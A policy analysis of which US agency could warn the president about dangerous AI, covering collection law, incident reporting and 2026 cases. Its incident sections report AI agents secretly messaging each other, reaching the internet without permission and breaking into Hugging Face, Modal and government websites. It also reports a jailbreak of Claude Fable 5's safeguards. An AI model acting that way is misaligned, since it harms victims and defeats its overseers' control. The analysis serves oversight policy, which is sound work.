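Borrowing engineers from the companies would help a warning office only if they worked on evaluation. The half-dozen Anthropic engineers at the NSA were reportedly there to conduct offensive cyber operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

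Computing power matters most for testing foreign models. When a company cooperates, testers can usually run its model on the company's own machines. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data. Testers would have to run a stolen or downloaded Chinese model on rented servers or the Energy Department's supercomputers. The department chose its chips and software for scientific simulation as well as AI, so running a large language model on them could take extra work.

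On this evidence CAISI is the strongest candidate for measuring general ability and AI's share of research, even though it is the smallest.

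## What agencies may learn from American AI companies, and what they learned in 2026

American companies hold much of the data that a warning office would need. Intelligence officers may try to steal test results from a Chinese laboratory but not from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the office would have to get the data with the companies' consent, from public sources, or through a law that requires companies to report it.

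### How the law treats an American AI company

Congress defines "national intelligence" broadly. The National Security Act's definition, in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2023), covers all intelligence, "regardless of the source" and whether gathered inside or outside the country, that pertains to more than one agency and involves a threat to the United States or any other matter bearing on national or homeland security. Congress adopted this wording in 2004, after the September 11 attacks, replacing a definition that left out most of the FBI's counterintelligence and law enforcement work.

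The definition covers only "intelligence," which includes foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Foreign intelligence is information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organizations and people, or about international terrorism. Counterintelligence concerns protection against foreign spying and sabotage. If Google discovered that its newest model could do most of its researchers' work, that discovery would be neither foreign intelligence nor counterintelligence. Congress wrote "includes," which arguably leaves room for other kinds of intelligence, but even a broader definition wouldn't give anyone permission to collect the information.

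The main rules on intelligence collection are in *Executive Order 12333*, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and President George W. Bush last amended in 2008. The order protects "United States persons," a term that includes citizens, permanent residents and US corporations, except corporations that a foreign government directs and controls. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all United States persons. The California subsidiary of a private Chinese company could be one too.

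An intelligence agency may collect, keep or share information about a United States person only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. Those procedures must allow for several kinds of information, including:

- public information, and anything the person consents to share
- foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, including about corporations
- information necessary to protect the safety of people or organizations
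- satellite or aerial images that don't target specific United States persons
- information that an agency comes across by accident and that may point to a crime

Inside the United States, agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence to learn about the domestic activities of United States persons. For example, the NSA couldn't intercept the messages of an engineer at an American laboratory to find out what the laboratory had built, even if he was there on a temporary visa and so wasn't a United States person himself.

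Congress has also restricted collecting information about Americans because of activities the First Amendment protects, according to the text of the act on govinfo, the government's publications website. An agency should therefore not open a file on an AI researcher just because she wrote an essay warning about her employer.

### What follows for each office

ODNI may collect information only openly or from public sources, so its National Intelligence Council can't spy on an American laboratory. But under the White House order, the heads of all departments must give the director of national intelligence access to information relevant to national security, unless the law, the president or the attorney general excludes it. He can also send requests for collection and analysis to offices outside the intelligence community, which must respond "to the greatest extent possible."

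On paper, then, Director Jay Clayton could ask CAISI for its results on an unreleased American model and pass them to the council. That would give the council the American half of a net assessment. But companies volunteer for CAISI's tests, and they might volunteer less if they expected the results to go to the intelligence agencies. Confidentiality terms in their agreements might also restrict what CAISI could share.

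The NSA has far greater power than CAISI to collect information abroad, but little advantage at home. It can examine a model that a company offers, but it may not listen in on the company's staff to check whether they have shown it everything.

The FBI has the most room to act inside the United States, although hardly anyone proposes it as the office to warn of AGI. It can collect foreign intelligence at home and investigate crimes, using subpoenas and search warrants where a court or the law allows. Trump's June 2026 memorandum told the FBI, ODNI and the National Cyber Director to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The purpose was to get new models to national security staff faster, but the same contacts could help when something goes wrong. The FBI would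 have a reason to investigate an AI agent that broke into a company's computers, but not a model that became much better at research.

Like ODNI, the Energy Department's intelligence office may collect information only openly or from public sources. Its scientists could still help the NSA examine a company's model if the company agreed.

CAISI is in the Commerce Department and isn't part of the intelligence community. Its staff can ask a company about its models as part of their ordinary work, without first showing that the subject is foreign. The president could add CAISI to the intelligence community, which might give its staff more access to secrets about Chinese laboratories. But companies might then be more careful about what they told it, especially those with many customers abroad.

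### How information can reach the government

Agencies now learn about companies' AI models mainly through voluntary agreements. CAISI's testing agreements and the 30-day access under Executive Order 14409 both let the government examine models, but public descriptions of them don't mention a duty to report that a model has escaped from a test. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency about testing or include every frontier developer.

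Agencies could use contracts to learn more from AI companies than they seem to now. Intelligence agencies are allowed to buy goods and services from American companies, and for authorized purposes they can do so without revealing that they are the customer. An agency that buys access to a model could require the seller to report any serious incident within a day, or to report when its AI begins doing an agreed share of its research. A company could turn down the contract to avoid reporting, though the government is an attractive customer.

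The government came close to requiring regular reports in 2024. That September, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule based on Biden's Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that presidents have used to demand information from industry. Companies would have had to report every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, planned to do so within six months, or had a very large computing cluster. They would also have had to answer questions about how they protected their models and what their safety tests had found.

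Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized the rule. The rule would have helped officials follow trends, because they would have known about large models before release and about those that companies meant to keep for themselves. It would have been nearly useless in an emergency, because a company that lost control of an agent in early July might not have reported it until autumn.

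Some states now require faster reports. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, large developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

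California's definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A company whose agents broke into another firm and copied some data could reasonably argue that it had nothing to report.

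Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the state laws that do pass largely ask companies to write their own safety plans and follow them, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). The reports go to a state office. California may share them with the federal government, but a warning office in Washington would have to arrange this in advance.

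### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 is the best test of these arrangements because OpenAI later published a detailed timeline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents began leaving unauthorized messages for one another during a training run on May 12. In late May an internal team noticed this activity and saw that some agents had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, after the agents' activity had caused an outage. But the people leading the response didn't know about the agents' message board or why it mattered. They closed the weaknesses they knew about, and the company's cyber tests resumed.

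The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11 and kept attacking it until July 13. On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It didn't yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI's security software raised an alert on July 19, and the company's staff connected it to the Hugging Face attack on July 20. They told Hugging Face, then the public on July 21.

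Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized what its agents had done, according to Reuters reporting summarized in Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*. So the first federal agency to learn of the break-in seems to have heard about it from the victim. The FBI declined to comment, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, so it isn't clear whether the bureau told anyone who works on AI.

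OpenAI's public accounts of the break-in don't name any US agency that the company informed. A White House official said in the week of OpenAI's announcement that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation (Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*). It is unclear from the remark who briefed Kratsios or when.

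Members of Congress had to ask OpenAI for information. On July 31 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). The letter's footnotes cite OpenAI's website and news articles. On September 10 Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). He evidently thought the agencies still lacked it seven weeks after the company's announcement.

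The public also learned some of the details from victims. On July 28 an executive of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, said an OpenAI agent had broken into a Modal customer's system, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The same day OpenAI (2026) updated its first announcement to say that its agents had used four accounts on four other services, which it did not name.

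That week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pressing for the quick release of a new model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI said that no model it planned to release soon was involved in exploiting Hugging Face. Officials considering whether to support the release had no obvious way to check this.

OpenAI let outsiders examine the incident. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company, and METR took no payment. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look mainly at the week from July 7 to July 13, so they didn't determine when the company had learned of its agents' behavior. Senator Josh Hawley complained that they also couldn't question the internal model behind most of the attack, and he accused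 OpenAI of knowingly letting the tests continue. OpenAI says that some employees had seen warning signs but the people running the response hadn't understood them. That account is less damning but equally worrying for a warning office, because a government official stationed with the wrong team would have missed the signs too.

### The other cases of 2026

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It is less clear when Anthropic first learned of these cases and whether it told a federal agency before the public. On July 29 the testing company Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had entered a real website during a test that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI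 (2026) wrote that Irregular had also communicated about related incidents at other laboratories, which may have included Anthropic's.

The British government found a similar case itself. Its AI Security Institute began a cyber test on July 25 and noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the test and contained the activity within about an hour. The institute identified 19 events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. It told OpenAI on August 3, so in this case a government knew six days before the developer did.

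OpenAI's agents also went beyond their tasks on US government websites during the summer. One tried and failed to get into the website of the Education Department's civil rights office, according to the AI research lab Transluce. Another used login details it had found online to retrieve public Census Bureau data, and agents posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on another site. OpenAI confirmed the Census and SEC cases but said none of the incidents was a breach, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. The three agencies reported no harm to their systems and no access to private data.

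The public learned of these cases on September 25, when The New York Times reported them. OpenAI said it had found the incidents while reviewing its models' behavior after the Hugging Face break-in and had notified the agencies "in recent weeks." Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*). Some agencies may therefore have learned that an agent had misused their websites only after people outside the government had warned of such intrusions.

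The Australian government waited longest to be notified. On June 18 an OpenAI agent got around access restrictions on a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI learned of this in August, according to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*. It told the government on September 10, 84 days after the event, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public later that month. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, a Russian-language report that draws on the Associated Press.

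| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When a government knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | By July 16, from Hugging Face | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | Unclear | Unclear | July 30 |
| British government's tests | From July 25 | August 3 (OpenAI) | July 28 | August 4 |
| US government websites | Summer | Unclear | Weeks before September 25 | September 25 |
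| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | August | September 10 | Late September |

Altman said that OpenAI hadn't disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked and that it was dealing with the most severe ones first. Starting with the most severe is a sensible way to run an investigation, but a company that ranks incidents by the damage they caused may leave an early sign of a dangerous new ability until last, because the sign may have caused no damage.

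### Which office would have learned sooner

None of the candidate agencies was likely to discover the Hugging Face break-in before it happened. The National Intelligence Council and the NSA had no authority to watch OpenAI's internal systems. The main model responsible was for internal use only, so CAISI might never have received it for pre-release testing. The Energy Department had no role in the tests.

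The government could have identified the attacker sooner, though. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that his company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. Hugging Face is an American company and could have agreed to share its records with any agency. An office that heard about the attack by July 16 could have called the few companies able to build such an agent and asked each to check its logs. If OpenAI had looked that day, it might have discovered the problem up to four days earlier than it did, while its agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

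CAISI would have known whom to call at those companies, and the FBI had the victim's report. A joint center with staff from both could have made the connection within hours. The NSA's specialists could also have studied Hugging Face's records, but only if Hugging Face had asked or agreed.

The British case suggests that a government office learns fastest when it runs the test itself. The institute controlled the computers and had its own security monitoring, so it didn't rely on the developer to notice anything. CAISI is better placed than the other candidates to learn this early because testing is its main job. However, the institute's test also helped cause the problem. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards, but hadn't clearly explained how the agents could use the internet.

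Public sources might have provided the earliest warning. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki's moderators were deleting pages by June, a month before the Hugging Face break-in. Any American agency could lawfully have read the posts. An agency would have needed luck to find the wiki among millions of websites, but the moderators might have contacted an office with a well-known address for such reports.

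CNN reported that Transluce, an outside research group, traced unauthorized activity by AI agents back to at least March. Analysts at the council and the Energy Department are allowed to use the same sources, so the legal limits on collecting information about American companies don't explain why outsiders found so much first.

### Whether a voluntary system can work

OpenAI behaved fairly well once it understood what had happened in July. It told Hugging Face and the public within a day or so, and later published far more than any law required. Other companies disclosed incidents that embarrassed them. Much of the delay came from companies not noticing what their agents were doing. A legal deadline that starts when a company notices would not have shortened that part of the delay.

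In the Australian case, OpenAI learned of the access at some time in August, so between 10 and 40 of the 84 days passed after that. Under a 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have had to inform the Australian government between 7 and 37 days sooner, but at least 44 days would still have passed before it knew there was anything to report.

The two problems compound each other. If a company notices a share *d* of serious incidents and reports a share *r* of those, the government learns of a share *d* × *r*. For example, if the company notices half and reports 60% of those, officials hear about 30%. A strictly enforced duty to report would raise that to 50%. Monitoring that caught 90% of incidents would raise it to 54% without any new duty, and the two together would raise it to 90%. A duty to report without a duty to monitor could even make things worse, because a company that looked less carefully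 would have less to report.

Better monitoring seems achievable. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Since the incident, it has required such monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A law or contract could require companies to notify the government at the same point.

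The other weakness of a voluntary system is that the company decides what counts as an incident. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, it treated the German wiki as misalignment, meaning that the model did not behave as its developers intended, and said nothing in public. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers saw the agents abruptly stop posting after visitors linked to OpenAI had viewed the wiki. They inferred that employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI has since promised a framework for reporting misaligned behavior.

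What triggers a report therefore matters more than the deadline for filing it. If OpenAI had been required to report any agent that reached the internet against its instructions, officials might have received a report in late May, about six weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. That rule would also produce many trivial reports, so the office receiving them would need staff who could identify the few important ones. The government's October definitions of "control incident" and "near-miss" would be a reasonable starting point, but the practices that contain them are voluntary.

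OpenAI's requests to Congress support the case for a legal duty. In September the company called for mandatory national rules that would include incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. But when a group of House members asked for its internal records of the breach by August 24, it provided only some of them, on August 31, Mother Jones reported. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, so its account may be unsympathetic. If the dates are right, though, they show that a company willing to publish a report on its own terms may still be slow to answer other people's questions.

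The Super Intelligence Force's charter calls for a review of how the government learns of AI incidents, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The charter limits the force to existing powers, under which it could recommend better use of contracts, consent and public sources. A general duty to report would probably require an act of Congress, unless the administration revived the 2024 approach.

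A voluntary system will probably work worst for the event that an AGI warning is mainly about, a company's model quietly taking over most of its research. In most of the OpenAI cases, somebody outside the company had a reason to speak up. Hugging Face and Modal had suffered break-ins, and independent researchers could see what the agents had left on public websites. A model taking over research would leave no victim to call the FBI and nothing on a public website for researchers to find.

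## Whose warning would reach the president and be believed

If an office learned that an AI model was taking over a company's research, it would still have to get the news to the president past people with reasons to delay or soften it. AI models twice alarmed senior officials in the first half of 2026. Both times a company gave the warning, and the Treasury secretary, who had no responsibility for testing AI, did the most to pass it on.

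### Counting the hand-offs

One way to compare the routes is to count the people or offices that must pass on a message after the analyst writes it. These counts follow the formal chain of command and leave out junior supervisors.

| Route | Hand-offs before the president | Who could block or soften the message |
|---|---|---|
| President's Daily Brief | 3: the analyst's agency, the brief's editors, the Director of National Intelligence | Any of the three |
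| Commerce secretary, for CAISI | 3: CAISI's head, NIST's director, the secretary (2 while one man holds the first two jobs) | The secretary, or White House staff who now help run CAISI |
| Energy secretary | 2: the head of the intelligence office, the secretary | The secretary |
| NSA through the defense secretary | 3: the AI Security Center's chief, the NSA director, the secretary | The director or the secretary |
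| Super Intelligence Force | 4: the analyst's agency, a committee leader, the force's chair, the chief of staff | Any of the four, though the chair can go straight to the president |
| Public report to Congress | 4 or more: the agency, its department, usually the White House budget office, Congress | Anyone who clears the text before publication |

Suppose each person passes a message on intact 90% of the time. The message would survive two hand-offs 81% of the time, three 73% and four 66%. With two separate routes of three hand-offs each, it would arrive about 93% of the time, so adding a second route helps more than shortening the first. But Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, both oversees the daily brief and chairs the force. If both routes run through him, the message would arrive only about 87% of the time, and no more than 90% of the time even if everyone else were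 perfectly reliable.

The daily brief is fast, but the president has to pay attention to it. Politico reported in May 2025 that Trump had sat for 12 in-person briefings since his inauguration, fewer than one a week. The White House replied that he received intelligence constantly. He may also disagree with what he hears. In June 2025, reporters reminded him of then-director Tulsi Gabbard's testimony that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and he said he didn't care what she had said.

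A cabinet secretary can speak to the president without waiting for a briefing. However, an NSA warning that went through Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth might look like part of his public feud with Anthropic over its limits on military use of its models. The Pentagon told contractors to purge Anthropic's products, and within a month let them disregard the instruction for the time being, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The NSA can reach the White House without Hegseth, because it can contribute to the president's daily brief, and Executive Order 14409 already has the NSA director consult two White House officials about frontier models.

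The force's route to the president depends heavily on the chief of staff. Susie Wiles held that job when Trump created the force, but by November 19 Stephen Miller had replaced her, according to Blaze News' *White House frustration with Mullin?* (2026), which draws on Politico. That week Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, had suggested on television that AI might have caused a series of infrastructure outages, citing "one guy that's very smart with tech" whom he wouldn't name. Politico reported that Miller then had Clayton and Secretary of State Marco Rubio speak for the administration instead. An administration official disputed that account and said the White House simply wanted the best-informed person on each subject.

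A report to Congress is the slowest route, but it is the hardest to suppress once a law requires it. The White House can still delay a warning while other offices review it. In March 2026 news organizations reported that it had barred the release of a memo from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Counterterrorism Center warning state and local authorities of a higher threat during the war with Iran. *‘A lack of consistency’* (Talcott, 2026) reports that a spokeswoman said "nothing was blocked" and that another official described a standard review. Even on that account, three agencies couldn't issue a warning until other offices had cleared it. A classified notice to the congressional intelligence committees could be faster, and the law already requires agencies to keep those committees informed of their activities.

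### How alarm over Claude Mythos Preview reached the White House

In the spring case, the warning came from Anthropic itself. In early April 2026 it announced that it would release Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies because of the model's hacking ability. Fortune had revealed a draft of the announcement the week before. An Anthropic official said the company was in continuing talks with the government, including CISA and CAISI, about what the model could do, according to the Greek news report *Στο μικροσκόπιο της Fed το AI «Mythos»* from Reporter.gr. The Decoder reported that intelligence agencies and CISA were testing the model by mid-April. So two federal offices with technical staff had a channel to the company.

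Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the first publicly known move. On April 7 he and Jerome Powell, then the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Bessent later said the meeting was "less dramatic" than it seemed at the time (Fox News). The industry also warned him. Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that banks' fears of an outage in the Fed's payment systems helped draw him into AI policy.

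Vice President JD Vance heard about the danger at a White House briefing. Later in April he told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Google and Microsoft that the new models could let attackers disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. The Wall Street Journal article *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) doesn't identify who briefed him, so an intelligence agency or CAISI may deserve more credit than the public record gives it.

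Bessent's message also reached Wiles, who had not usually dealt with AI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that she was receptive to his concern about the financial system. She met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that month. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) relays Wall Street Journal reporting that one senior official called the episode a "red flashing light" and that officials held urgent calls around the clock for days.

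The response then slowed. The White House had put National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross in charge. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect infrastructure and banks. Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, according to Axios. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, had said publicly that Mythos was not an existential threat if companies used such tools to strengthen their defenses. In May he persuaded Trump to drop a draft order that would have given the government a longer review of new models. This surprised and angered Wiles and Bessent, who later pushed Trump to sign a weaker version.

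Trump signed that order on June 2, eight weeks after the bank meeting. The warning had reached the top of the government within days, but an adviser outside the formal chain of command changed what the president did about it. An office that sends a memo and has nobody present when the president decides can't answer an objection like Sacks's, whether or not the objection is right.

### How the June suspension began

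On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Within three days the government forced the company to take it offline.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did that day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) attributes this account to sources familiar with Amazon. A person quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a copy of a Politico article, said instead that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. If so, officials were already looking for problems, and the warning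 reached them less by chance than the first account suggests.

At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It isn't clear whether they had tested Fable themselves. If they were only repeating what they had heard from Amazon, their calls added nothing to Amazon's evidence.

The next day the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the flaw or withdraw its models. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Officials said they had already spent hours trying to persuade the company. Just after 5 p.m. a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred foreign nationals anywhere from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without government approval. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for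 everyone by about 10 p.m.

Experts disagreed about whether the alarm was justified. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and that people could get the same results from other models. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion. She said the Amazon researchers had found weaknesses by asking questions any defender would ask. A White House official said that the NSA had reviewed the findings and that its assessment was "proof" of the risk, according to *Inside the Whirlwind 24 Hours* (2026), but this is weak evidence because the source is a blog's rewrite of Politico's reporting. Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence," according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

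A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had also notified the government of the June 9 release several times and that the government hadn't objected. Either the offices that could have tested Fable missed a serious flaw, or the White House shut down a product over a minor one. A warning office with a written threshold would have had to say before the release what kind of flaw would justify stopping it.

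The NSA was also pushing for emergency export controls, even before Fable came out, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by Herrera and Nolan. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The NSA's request had not yet produced an order when Jassy called. Lutnick signed one the next day. The NSA's push may have helped, but the call from a chief executive seems to have been decisive.

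Bessent probably took Jassy seriously partly because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown. People generally find a warning more credible when it goes against the interests of the person who gives it. But Amazon also sells its own AI models, so its interests were mixed. Rivals can also damage a messenger's credibility. *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) reported that in September, critics of Amodei prepared a briefing aimed at Trump before the dinner to make Amodei look bad.

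### Closeness and independence

Both cases favored people close to the president. Scholars of intelligence have argued since the 1940s about how close analysts should be to the officials they serve.

Sherman Kent, who later ran the CIA's estimates board, argued in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949) that analysts who are too distant don't know what policymakers need, while analysts who are too close start to share policymakers' hopes and lose their objectivity. He considered too much distance the more common danger, but he still wanted intelligence to be administratively separate from policy. In a review the same year, *The Function of Intelligence*, the political scientist Willmoore Kendall argued that Kent kept analysts too remote. Kendall thought they should help elected leaders see where American action could change events, as well as forecast what foreigners would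 do.

Kendall's point applies strongly to AGI. An analyst can't choose a sensible threshold for warning without knowing what the president could do with the warning and what harm a false alarm would do. For example, an analyst who knew that officials were considering a mandatory pause in training would want to report a sharp rise in the share of research done by AI much sooner than one who thought the report was for general information.

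The opposite danger is politicization, or shaping intelligence to suit a policy. Paul Pillar was the National Intelligence Officer for the Middle East before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006), he argued that the Bush administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. He described the pressure on analysts as mostly subtle. They knew which conclusions their superiors would welcome, and reports that supported the war met less resistance on their way up.

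Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2011) casts some doubt on the idea that distance from policymakers protects analysts from political pressure. Rovner compared several disputes, including those over enemy strength in Vietnam and Iraq's weapons, and found that leaders tend to pressure analysts after committing publicly to a policy that faces serious domestic opposition. If he is right, the president's existing promises matter more than where the warning office is in the government. Trump has repeatedly promised that the United States will lead in AI, and many voters want to slow AI down. Analysts who warned that an American laboratory had become dangerous would therefore face pressure from the start, whichever office they worked in.

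Richard Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) puts much of the blame for famous intelligence failures on leaders who received warnings and didn't act on them. Closeness to the president might help, since a president is more likely to believe someone he knows. Bessent may have succeeded because Wiles and business leaders trusted him. One source told Axios that companies running critical infrastructure saw him as "a sober actor."

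### The dismissals of May 2025

Analysts at the National Intelligence Council have a recent reason to fear reaching an unwelcome conclusion. In March 2025 Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport Venezuelans accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua, claiming that Venezuela's government directed the gang. In an assessment dated April 7, the council concluded that the government probably was not directing the gang's operations in the United States, although FBI analysts partly disagreed. Gabbard's acting chief of staff had asked for changes so that opponents couldn't use the assessment against her or Trump, according to emails that The New York Times reported. The council kept its main conclusion.

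ODNI released the assessment in early May after a freedom of information request. About a week later, Gabbard dismissed Michael Collins, the council's acting chair, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was working with Trump to end the "weaponization and politicization" of the intelligence agencies, and officials accused Collins and Langan-Riekhof of political bias. Representative Jim Himes said that without evidence to justify the firings, the agencies' staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president's politics.

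Gabbard's supporters and critics accused each other of politicization, and the public evidence doesn't settle why she dismissed the two officials. The timing alone could still deter analysts. A council member who had to write in 2027 that an American company, not China, posed the most urgent AI danger would remember that the last leaders to contradict a presidential claim in a published assessment lost their jobs.

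### Offices with a second job

Each candidate for the warning job also has other duties that could bias its judgment.

Clayton has the most obvious conflict of interest. By law, the intelligence he provides should be objective and independent of political considerations. But in the announcement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), Trump told the force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." With both jobs, he could easily be too quick to report a Chinese breakthrough, which would support moving faster, and too slow to report a dangerous American one, which would support slowing down. He may resist both temptations, but a president would have trouble telling whether he had.

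The NSA's conflict of interest is harder to judge. The Congressional Research Service notes that Trump ordered agencies to give national security staff broad access to the most advanced models in the same week that he told the NSA to build a test for dangerous ones. An agency that depends on Mythos might be expected to protect it, but the NSA reportedly wanted stricter export limits on Mythos in June. This is some evidence of independence, though export limits also help an agency that uses the model to find weaknesses in foreign networks, because foreigners can't use the same model to repair them. A recommendation by the NSA to limit its own use of Mythos would be stronger evidence.

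CAISI has to keep the companies' goodwill, and the June order may have made that harder. Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, signed the order, and Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, held technical meetings on the dispute in Washington. A company deciding whether to show CAISI an unfinished model now has reason to wonder whether an alarming result could lead to a similar order. The Energy Department's problem is money, because the secretary who would warn the president also has to defend the Genesis Mission's budget.

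The usual reply is that involvement brings knowledge, and the spring of 2026 offers good evidence for it. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (CNBC, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve helped warn the banks about Mythos Preview but had no access to the model for at least three months afterward, so it had to rely on what others told it. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA, which defends civilian government networks, got full access only in June and still lacked clear guidance from the White House. By contrast, NSA staff were using the model on real networks, and few people in government were better able to judge it.

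But someone can know a model well without being responsible for promoting it. An NSA operator who uses Mythos every day needs to know its abilities well, but doesn't need to care whether America stays ahead. The conflict of interest is more serious for the person who signs the warning. Clayton could reduce his by letting a career official send the judgment to the president in its original wording, and attaching any disagreement of his own.
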